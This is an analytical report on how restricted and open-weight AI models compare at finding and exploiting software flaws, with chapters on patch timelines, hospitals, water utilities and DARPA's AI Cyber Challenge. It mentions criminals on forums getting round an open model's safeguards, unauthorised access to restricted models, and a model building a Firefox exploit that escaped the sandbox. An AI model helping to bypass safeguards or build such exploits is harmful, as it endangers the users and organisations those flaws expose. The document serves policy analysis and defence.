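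Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the set-up in Mozilla's report uses 64 or more specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A criminal could rent the hardware or use a hosted copy, but would leave traces with the provider. The head start is therefore shorter against a state or a rich criminal group than against one person with a good home computer. Even that person may not be far behind, since a 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

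### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The six-month point was only reached on 2 December, so it is too early to judge the forecast fully.

OpenAI had reached a similar level before Anthropic made the forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, within weeks of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

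Open-weight models got close to Mythos Preview during the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

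Kimi K3 was still much weaker overall, reaching step 17 on average while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result in the test is running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

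An attacker can make up for a low average success rate by trying repeatedly, though. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Nobody is monitoring the simulated network, but a real company might notice the failed attempts.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and scored 160 on Epoch AI's index. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the model has reached Mythos's level "by all measures", but its Epoch AI score is five points below Mythos Preview's and 11 below those of the best closed models as of October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of five points may not mean much.

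The evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap, even with a restricted model, when it had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), a Romanian report based on a WIRED article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the permissions of its restricted Daybreak programme, completed about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where a model had to use one company's network to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and DeepSeek completed 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

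The early end of Anthropic's forecast range now looks more likely than the late end. Attackers can already download models close to Mythos Preview, including GLM-5.3, which became available four months after Mythos Preview launched. But the forecast was about many companies, and the clearest evidence so far concerns OpenAI, with Z.ai close behind.

### How else the head start shrinks

A rival such as OpenAI can shorten the head start without publishing any weights, because it chooses its own customers and safeguards. If two companies have equally capable models, attackers need only the one that is easier to access. Anthropic could have limited Mythos Preview to 50 organisations for years without affecting who could use GPT-5.5.

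Another company can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, by training its own model on the original's answers. This is cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch, but the copy learns only from the answers the original gives. If the original refuses to write exploits, those answers will contain plenty of ordinary programming and few exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than the leaders at exploits. If so, restricting the most dangerous answers lengthens the head start in hacking, which would fit the longer lags in that field.

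Anyone who steals the weights gets the full model at once. Vetting customers does not prevent this, because customers never receive the weights. Protection depends on how well the developer secures its own computers and staff. The press has also reported people getting access to restricted models without permission.

Some open-weight developers now create a short head start themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model. Two weeks would let a partner find and fix a few flaws but would hardly give users time to install the patches.

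Criminals quickly take an interest in new open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and on 25 June Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get round the model's safeguards. Some had got the model to explain how.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

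Critics of restricted access sometimes argue that smaller or public models can find the same flaws as Mythos. Whether a test supports this depends on how much code the model has to search.

Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, the units that make up software, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model recognises all 10 but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the 10 flawed functions, it scores 10 out of 10, but so would a model that calls every function flawed. If the tester gives it the whole program, it produces about 410 reports, of which 400 are wrong. These figures are invented, but software maintainers already receive false alarms like these. Choosing which code to show the model also makes its task easier, since some flaws appear only when two distant pieces of code interact.

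In Anthropic's comparison in June, less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. This may have been closer to the easier kind of test, because Anthropic says the original request pointed the model to the code. The comparison is good evidence that those flaws were easy to find, but poor evidence that the weaker models could search Linux as well as Mythos can.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a test by the security company Hacktron. The company gave eight models the same tools and asked them to search the whole codebase of Fider, an open-source program for collecting customers' suggestions. The models had to find 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had patched after the models' training data ended, and they had no internet access to look up the answers. The best closed models did better than the open-weight ones, but Pedhapati and colleagues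 call the gap "narrow and closing fast".

The design guards well against memorised answers. But Fider is small by the authors' own account, and other companies' AI tools originally found the 15 flaws, so the test covers only flaws that AI could find. A model that does well on Fider may still do badly on larger software, such as a browser or an operating system.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes repairs to the browser's code before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox and the changes published since. For about $1,000, it built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, even if they didn't click or download anything.

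A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, and took 12 to 48 hours each time. The published repairs showed the model where to find some of the flaws it needed. But to escape the sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, it found a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October. A similar attack on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000.

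The Firefox result is the best evidence that a public model can do some of what made Mythos alarming, because GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw in a large, well-defended program. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 finds as many flaws as Mythos does. When Anthropic tried a similar task, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, built fewer.

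A model can pass an exploit test without finding the flaw the test was about. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on one exploit test the share of successes that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4 to 83.1 per cent, depending on the model. This matters for comparing models, but not to an attacker, who can use any flaw that gives access.

### A worked timeline

Suppose defenders get a restricted model on day 0 and attackers get an equivalent on day 150. The defenders' model finds a flaw on day 30, the report reaches the maintainer on day 60, and the maintainer releases a patch on day 74. A user who takes 60 days to install the patch is safe on day 134, 16 days before attackers get their model, but one who takes 120 days isn't safe until day 194, 44 days after attackers get it.

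Several changes could help the slower user, who would otherwise be 44 days late.

| Change | Attackers get the model | Slower user is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer patches on the day the report arrives | Day 150 | Day 180 | 30 days late |
| Finder reports the flaw on the day it is found | Day 150 | Day 164 | 14 days late |
| Developer keeps the head start going 30 days longer | Day 180 | Day 194 | 14 days late |
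| User installs the patch in 60 days | Day 150 | Day 134 | 16 days early |

A day saved at any stage is worth the same, but installation takes the longest, so it offers the most days to save. Faster reporting is the next best option and is worth as much as another month of restriction. Many flaws found in open-source software are still unreported.

The invented figure of 14 days for patching matches the average that Anthropic gave for serious bugs. Installation times vary too much for one real figure to replace the 60 and 120 days, but a recent Linux flaw shows how they build up. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that can let an attacker take over certain servers remotely without logging in. Linux's developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many users, were still preparing theirs. Most of their users had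 nothing to install for about two weeks after the flaw became public. A similar wait would use up nearly all of the quicker user's 16 spare days.

Automatic updates get fixes to users faster, but some people still update late. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect these users. In September, Mozilla began releasing new versions of Firefox more often, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). GLM-5.3's attacks worked on versions from this faster schedule. Mozilla put out six releases in under six weeks, or roughly one a week, so an attack that takes 12 to 48 hours to build can still be ready days before the next release.

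The timeline also assumes that attackers can't use the flaw until they have a model able to find it. If they can locate it from the patch, they may need only a weaker model that they already have. With a patch on day 74 and two days to write the exploit, attacks could begin on day 76. The quicker user would then be exposed for 58 days and the slower one for 118. Keeping the restricted model from attackers for another month or year wouldn't change either number. Finding the flaw earlier wouldn't help either, because every later step would also happen earlier. The exposure would be shorter only if the user installed the patch faster or blocked the attack in another way.

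For the Linux flaw, administrators could do the latter by switching off the affected feature and restarting the services that use it, or by adding a firewall rule that blocks a rare type of network traffic. But they still have to know about the flaw and make the change. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the kind of connection involved, and saw signs that people were already searching for vulnerable ones.

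Not every patch leads to an exploit this quickly, as the failure on Chrome shows. For flaws that are hard to exploit even with the patch, the later date, day 150, is more realistic.

### What restriction can buy

Restriction helps most before a patch comes out, when an attacker would have to find the flaw unaided. It suits companies that control their own code and updates, and there is some evidence that Glasswing's members used the opportunity. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large American companies that got Mythos Preview in April. These companies disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology companies that couldn't get the model, or roughly 36 extra flaws per company each month.

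The effect shrank to about 40 per cent when the paper compared the 13 with 26 large companies from outside China. This is probably the fairer comparison, because big software companies have more in common. Anthropic also chose the 13, perhaps because they were ready to act, and disclosing a flaw doesn't necessarily protect users from it. Still, even the smaller figure suggests that early access produced a real gain.

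Restricting access to the best models doesn't stop attackers who don't need new flaws, so it won't make a company that still hasn't installed patches from 2023 any safer. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that opportunistic criminals do well enough with flaws that are years old, and that he had seen no rise in the use of unknown ones by September. These criminals already use AI to write deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of their attacks, and ordinary models can do all of that.

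Lambert goes further and argues that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He first made the argument several weeks before 30 October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and he could see little harm. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws, which people called "Black October", then strained emergency response teams. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous, and conceded that "fine" may not be the right word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs.

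His evidence was weak support for either conclusion. A month is a short time to notice break-ins that attackers want to hide, and they also need time to build a new model into their work. But a rush of disclosures doesn't necessarily mean a rush of attacks, and many of the people finding those flaws were defenders. Nobody has shown that open-weight models caused what happened in October.

Once attackers have a comparable model, restricting access mainly slows defenders down. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Pedhapati and colleagues want an open-weight model because they worry that a government will cut off a closed one, or that its developer will quietly weaken it for security work. Their worry is reasonable after the events of June, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the defenders or attackers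 who have downloaded it.

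## Hospitals, utilities and the limits of diffusion

Some people argue that because open-weight models are spreading, developers should stop restricting their own models, compete for customers and let defenders buy what they need. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made this case during the June 2026 shutdown.

### The case for releasing the models

R Street argues that access tiers deny tools to defenders who weren't selected, without stopping attackers. Its main evidence about attackers comes from AISLE, a security company. AISLE showed eight models the code containing a well-known flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD, an operating system. All eight detected it, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole operating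 system. R Street's broader point has still become stronger since June, because GLM-5.3 has found an unpublished flaw in Firefox.

R Street imagines a bank and an attacker with the same model to show what defenders would gain. The bank would have the advantage because it can continuously scan its own source code and repair what it finds. A patch permanently removes a flaw, which makes any exploit for it useless. R Street also expects small organisations to lose out whenever a company or an official decides who gets access, because large firms can afford lawyers and lobbyists. It would rather have developers compete for customers than for official favour.

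A market can also protect people who never buy a model, including staff at a clinic who don't know that Mythos exists. When a cloud company repairs its own service, every customer gets the repair. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and a security company can put a better detector into a product that hospitals already use.

Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, warned in the spring that widening access to Mythos too soon could endanger hospitals. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, it cited Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate break-ins. Criminals have used the program against hospitals and others since it appeared in 2012, and Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner made little progress in stopping them until 2023. Health-ISAC also expected tools like Mythos to spread worldwide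 by late 2026, so its warning was about how much time hospitals would have to prepare.

R Street mentions hospitals and utilities along with banks, but discusses only banks in detail. A bank has engineers, money and its own code, while a water utility with two operators usually has neither the source code for its pump controllers nor anyone who could repair it. R Street's evidence about cheap models also weakens its case for these organisations. If a model costing 11 cents per million tokens is good enough to find serious flaws, hospitals have been free to use one for some time, so lack of permission can't be the main thing stopping them.

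### Organisations that attackers have mostly ignored

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls organisations of this kind "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle with basic precautions such as prompt patching. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, treat security as essential to their business and can adopt new techniques quickly. The paper was written in August 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and draws mostly on companies in general, not on hospitals or utilities.

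The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats whether AI will favour attack or defence as an open question. Murphy and Stone think the answer makes little difference to a hospital or utility that doesn't invest in defence. An earlier paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra spending by both sides helps attackers at first, because any flaw they find is probably one the defender has missed. At high levels of spending it helps defenders, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws in a system. But an organisation that spends almost nothing on defence never reaches that level.

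A 2025 British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used a second proof of identity for logins, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Businesses may install updates quickly without a written policy, or ignore the policy they have. Even so, many organisations appear to lack precautions that don't require AI.

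Large companies can be trailing-edge too. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used for websites. Its staff began patching at once and finished within days, but missed an application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that application in May and went unnoticed until the end of July. By then they had taken records on about 148 million people. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and to automate patching, and it had done neither. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten application. But Equifax already had a security team and knew about the flaw, so access to a better tool probably would not have been enough.

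Most organisations with such habits have nevertheless escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of attackers. Attackers had to choose the target, adapt the exploit, find their way around the network and sort through what they stole. Relatively few people had the skills. Many of those who did could earn a good living legally, and some of the rest feared arrest. A badly protected company could therefore go years without an attack, and its managers could reasonably decide to spend the security budget on something else.

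### When a cheaper attack becomes worthwhile

Suppose it costs a criminal $10,000, mostly in skilled labour, to attack a small company. He has a 4 per cent chance of collecting a $50,000 ransom, so he would collect $2,000 on average and lose $8,000 per attempt. If AI reduces his costs to $500, he makes an average profit of $1,500. The company is now worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed. To make the attack unprofitable again, the company would have to cut his chance of success from 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

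The figures are invented, but they illustrate Murphy and Stone's main economic argument. The shortage of labour also protects some companies that are worth attacking. If a gang has time for 200 attacks a year, it will choose the 200 most profitable targets and ignore the next thousand. An AI that does most of the work lets the gang attack those too. It also lets people without much technical knowledge become attackers, and may make attackers harder to catch. Investigators often identify a group by the code it reuses, the hours it works and its other habits, and an AI can write new code at any hour.

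This explanation fits a small water utility or a rural clinic better than a large hospital. Criminals already know that hospitals hold valuable records and can't tolerate long interruptions. If the expected gain from attacking a hospital is $60,000, an attack that cost $10,000 was already profitable. Cheaper attacks may still make hospitals more frequent targets, but they make the greatest difference to organisations that used to be too small to be worth attacking. This calculation also doesn't apply to a government that wants to frighten people and doesn't need a ransom.

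Attackers can also use a published flaw sooner, as the 30-minute React exploit showed. One of the two authors built exploits for several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. Ordinary network tools can scan most of the internet's addresses in minutes for machines that might have the flaw, and AI can help sort the results. A company that installs every patch within two weeks would be ahead of most British businesses but could still be too late. Lagging organisations therefore have to become faster than today's leaders, who are likely to improve too.

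### Equipment that is hard to patch or disconnect

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, American agencies issued an urgent warning to infrastructure operators about programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps and valves. The version published by the Virginia Department of Health (2026) advised water utilities to limit these controllers' exposure to the public internet. On 26 July, four days after the agencies updated the warning, an attack began on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency soon had reports of attacks from at least seven states, and some of the attacks had disrupted operations.

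In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped and residents had to save water while the city used a reserve tank. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and that some other utilities had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period and tell customers to boil their water.

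The attackers didn't need a model like Mythos for this. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, notes that many such controllers are so old that their manufacturers no longer issue security updates. Engineers often installed them assuming nobody outside the plant could reach them. A model could find many new flaws in one of these controllers without making its owner any safer, because nobody will write the patches.

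Newer controllers get patches, but utilities can't always install them promptly. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told NPR that the manufacturer has to certify each fix first. Restarting a controller to apply a fix may also mean stopping the pump it runs.

Disconnecting a controller from the internet creates work that a utility may not have the staff to do. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, a remote connection lets one employee watch a distant tank, answer an alarm at night or have the supplier diagnose a fault. Without it, somebody has to drive there. Cavendish, a town in Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. One Minnesota wastewater operator told NPR that he had deliberately kept such technology out of his plant because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise.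 That decision probably made his plant safer, and it didn't require AI.

A hospital can't easily return to manual work. A security consultant explained in Shaw Local's *Hospital cyberattacks grow more sophisticated as AI lowers barriers* (2026) that a hospital may run dozens of connected applications around the clock, each with its own weaknesses. A patch to the laboratory's software could interrupt test results in the emergency department, so the hospital has good reason to test the patch and wait for a quiet hour, even though delay is also dangerous.

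Recovery after an attack is also slow. Hughes (2026), in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*, reports that an American non-profit health system was still working at limited capacity a week after an attack. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* covers a survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. Of these, 59 per cent were confident that their hospital could work safely without its main patient records for 24 hours, but only 32 per cent for 48 hours and 14 per cent for 72. Only a quarter said their hospital had fully rehearsed such a failure in the past year. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of patient safety, but the respondents have some knowledge of their hospitals' preparations.

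### Harm that the organisation doesn't pay for

Suppose a hospital could spend $300,000 a year to reduce its annual risk of a serious attack from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If an attack would cost the hospital $3 million, the spending would save it an average of $180,000 a year, which is less than it spends. But if the attack would also do $4 million worth of harm to patients and neighbouring hospitals, the total saving would average $420,000 a year, and the spending would be worthwhile for society. A cheaper AI tool might change the hospital's decision, but only if the whole annual cost, including staff, fell below $180,000.

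The figures are again invented, but the harm to others is real. John Riggi, a cybersecurity adviser to the American Hospital Association, explains in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* that after an attack, ambulances carrying stroke or heart attack patients may have to travel to a more distant hospital. The hospitals that take them in become overloaded, even though they weren't attacked. Attacks can also delay cancer treatment and surgery. After an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center, clinics across the state closed and doctors lost normal access to records, according to Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety*.

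Hospitals are beginning to bear some of the cost of cyberattacks themselves. Dyrda (2026), in *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk*, reports that the rating agency Fitch has linked breaches to financial stress and credit ratings at vulnerable providers. A hospital that expects to pay more for loans after an attack has another reason to prevent one. But a credit rating measures the risk to lenders, not to patients whose ambulances are diverted. A downgrade could also leave a poor hospital with even less to spend on security.

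Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to invest mainly after an attack, when it may be too late. Security experts are already scarce and would be harder to hire if many organisations wanted them at once, and replacing old systems can take years. The response to the water attacks has followed this pattern so far. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) describes growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities, three weeks after the attacks and more than four months after the April warning.

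### Selling to 150,000 water systems

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems. Suppose fitting an AI monitoring product to one of them costs $20,000 in engineering work. That is nearly $12 per resident in Braham, but about one cent per resident in a city of 1.7 million. A vendor will try to sell to the larger city first, even if the product costs almost nothing to copy.

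Murphy and Stone give a technical reason why this cost may remain high. Programmers use a fairly small number of languages, so one code review tool can work for many customers. But each organisation's network is different, and someone has to connect a monitoring tool to its mix of old and new equipment. Running a model on all the network's traffic also costs money every month. Competition should lower the price of the model, but it will do less to lower the cost of having an engineer connect the tool.

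It is hard even to warn so many small organisations. WaterISAC, which shares information about threats in the American water sector, held a call for its 400 or so members after the July attacks. That is about 0.3 per cent of the country's systems, although large utilities probably serve a far larger share of the population. When attackers linked to Iran hit the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, it had never had outside help with cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times article *States, Congress wrestle with cybersecurity after Iran hacks small-town water utilities* (2024) also reports that utilities struggle to pay for security when they can't afford to maintain their pipes. Some public authorities also fought new security rules because they suspected private water companies of using the cost to force them to sell.

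*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. A state that can't obtain, afford and operate the best defensive AI faces stronger attackers without getting stronger defences. A finance ministry without access to Mythos is in a similar position to a small utility, though it can negotiate with other governments.

A utility that buys a tool still needs someone to supervise it. Suppose the tool raises 40 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one operator's day in a town with only two operators. The utility could let the tool act without approval, but then a false alarm might shut down a working pump. In a hospital, a false alarm might disconnect the laboratory at night.

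Software maintainers have the same problem with AI-written vulnerability reports, which can take an expert hours or days to check, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). In a controlled contest described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI defenders patched systems successfully in 54.3 per cent of cases, while AI attackers got in 28.3 per cent of the time. But the defenders' advantage disappeared once they had to work under operational constraints, such as keeping the service available. The contest used prepared systems and 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital in late 2026. However, hospitals and utilities face constraints of this kind all the time.

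### Whether attacks have risen as predicted

Murphy and Stone predicted a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future. The best annual figures so far show a smaller increase. The FBI received 3,611 complaints in 2025 about ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, up about 14 per cent from 3,156 in 2024, according to SC Media. Complaints from critical infrastructure had risen by 9 per cent the year before, according to the FBI.

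These numbers are a poor measure of the total, because most victims don't complain to the FBI. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the complaints as a small fraction of all ransomware activity. A rise could also mean that more victims are reporting attacks. But if attacks on neglected organisations had multiplied during 2025, the complaints should have shown some sign of it.

The figures for hospitals are even less certain. The American Hospital Association (2026) says the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in health care in 2025, a total of 642 incidents. TechTarget's *FBI IC3*, which covers the same FBI report, gives 278 ransomware attacks and 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, the Association may have mistaken the total for the ransomware figure, or TechTarget may have mistaken the ransomware figure for the total. Both say that ransomware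 hit health care more than any other sector.

The modest rise in 2025 does not refute the prediction, since the strongest hacking models appeared only in 2026. But it suggests that attacks had not yet become as cheap as in the example above, or that something besides a shortage of skilled labour was holding criminals back, such as the need to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a comparable count for this year is some months away.

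The water attacks look more like the predicted surge. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency counted five attacks on water authorities over two years. In July 2026 attacks affected more than 30 systems in Minnesota in two days, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports nine more in Michigan. Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets having their operations affected at once. However, FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that the state counted every system where investigators found signs of malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water. The 2021 count probably used a different definition.

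The cause also differs from the one Murphy and Stone describe. CyberScoop reports that the US government blamed Iran for the campaign, and the two countries were at war. A state with its own hackers and a political motive might have attacked the same exposed controllers without AI. The attacks are evidence that small utilities are easy targets, but not that falling costs led attackers to choose them.

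Better evidence about the effort attacks require came on 19 August, when American agencies warned of attacks on another make of controller, the Siemens S7. Maryland Rural Water Association's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and EPA Issue Urgent Advisory* reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts that read and changed the controllers' data, and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. According to the website Breached.Company, the agencies said that AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write them. This is the change Murphy and Stone described, in one of the sectors where it could do the most harm. However, the agencies' statement is a judgement by investigators and does not measure how many attacks happened only because of AI.

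Surveys have measured poor security habits, and officials have documented exposed equipment and long recoveries, but other parts of the argument are inferences. Murphy and Stone infer that a shortage of attackers protected weak organisations, mainly from the fact that there were far more weak organisations than attacks. They also consider whether criminals may have held back to avoid provoking governments, and doubt this restraint would last once many more people could attack. They have no direct evidence of why attackers left particular companies alone. The claim that vendors neglect small customers is also inferred, from the cost of serving them.

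### How far other people's repairs help

These problems would matter less if suppliers' fixes reached every hospital and utility. Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge organisations benefit when leading-edge companies fix software that both use. The benefit is greatest with cloud services, because the supplier installs the patch itself. For example, if a clinic uses a large cloud company's email service, that company's security team protects the clinic's email.

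Suppose a hospital has 100 systems, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of carrying a flaw that an attacker could use on a given day. An attacker who tries every system has about an 87 per cent chance of getting in. If the suppliers of 60 of those systems use AI to make them completely secure, the hospital benefits without doing any work, but the attacker's chance only falls to about 55 per cent.

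Fixes can also reach users late or not at all. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, had a simple fix, and users of many web servers and browsers got it quickly. But makers of industrial control systems and network equipment had included OpenSSL in their products. Each had to rebuild its product, test it and send out an update, which took weeks. Some of the makers had gone out of business, so their customers never got one. AI might shorten the testing, but customers would still need a maker that could issue the update.

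Depending on a supplier creates its own risk. Shaw Local reports that, as early as January 2025, an intruder got into systems at Cerner, which supplied medical records software to OSF Saint Clare Medical Center in Illinois. Cerner told the hospital in September, and the hospital told patients in late December, after the police had asked it to wait. Patching all the hospital's own computers on time would not have prevented this. Murphy and Stone still think an outside supplier, even one with mediocre security, may be safer than software that an organisation runs itself and neglects.

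Monitoring firms can help with weaknesses that no patch will fix. They can look for a controller exposed to the internet, notice a strange login at night and phone someone who can disconnect the machine. But the utility has to hire the firm, give it access and have somebody available to answer the phone. An organisation that does nothing about security won't have hired one. In Minnesota the state's IT service filled part of this gap, but only after the attacks had begun.

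The precautions that Minnesota then recommended included replacing default passwords, removing unnecessary internet connections, separating the controllers from the office network and keeping offline backups. A supplier can't do these remotely for a utility that has never asked for help. None needs a powerful model, and a capable technician might do most of them at a small plant in a few days. If each of the 152,000 water systems took three days, the work would total 456,000 days, or about a year for 2,000 technicians. Public programmes are one way to pay for this work, but their funding is still in dispute.

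## Public programmes that turn access into defence

The US government was funding automated software repair long before Anthropic restricted Mythos. From 2014 to 2016 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help. In 2023 it opened the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that could find and patch flaws in real open-source software. The earlier contest had used simplified programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the new one. ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, joined the AI Cyber Challenge in 2024. Teams could accept the contest's $29.5 million in prizes only if they agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, according to DARPA (2024). A hospital or a volunteer maintainer could then use the winning technology for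 free.

### How the systems find and fix a flaw

Most of the systems start with fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds millions of altered files or messages to the software under test to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing works poorly on complicated formats. For example, if a flaw lies in the code that reads forms inside a PDF, random changes mostly produce files that the software rejects at once. A language model can read the code, work out what a valid file looks like and write one that reaches the flaw.

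A file that reliably causes the crash proves that the flaw is real. The system then has a model look for the cause and write a patch. It rebuilds the software and runs it on the same file again. If the software no longer crashes and still passes its tests, the system submits the patch. Otherwise, it tries another patch, using the failed attempt as a guide.

### The 2025 final

Seven of 42 teams reached the August 2025 final, which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, some of it important to health care. Most of the flaws were new but modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. The teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

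| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof. A proof, patch or verdict submitted at the last minute earned half the points of an immediate one, but teams could revise their linked reports until the deadline without losing points. The rules were fairly lenient about mistakes. A team that got half its submissions on a project wrong lost only 6 per cent of its points for that project, and one that got 60 per cent wrong lost 13 per cent. Real maintainers are less tolerant, and the curl project closed its reward scheme for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

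In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. Many news reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

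The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java software and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. By either count, the systems did worse on real flaws than on planted ones, some of which were easy. Plain fuzzing, given enough time in a laboratory, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", and a patch only had to delete them.

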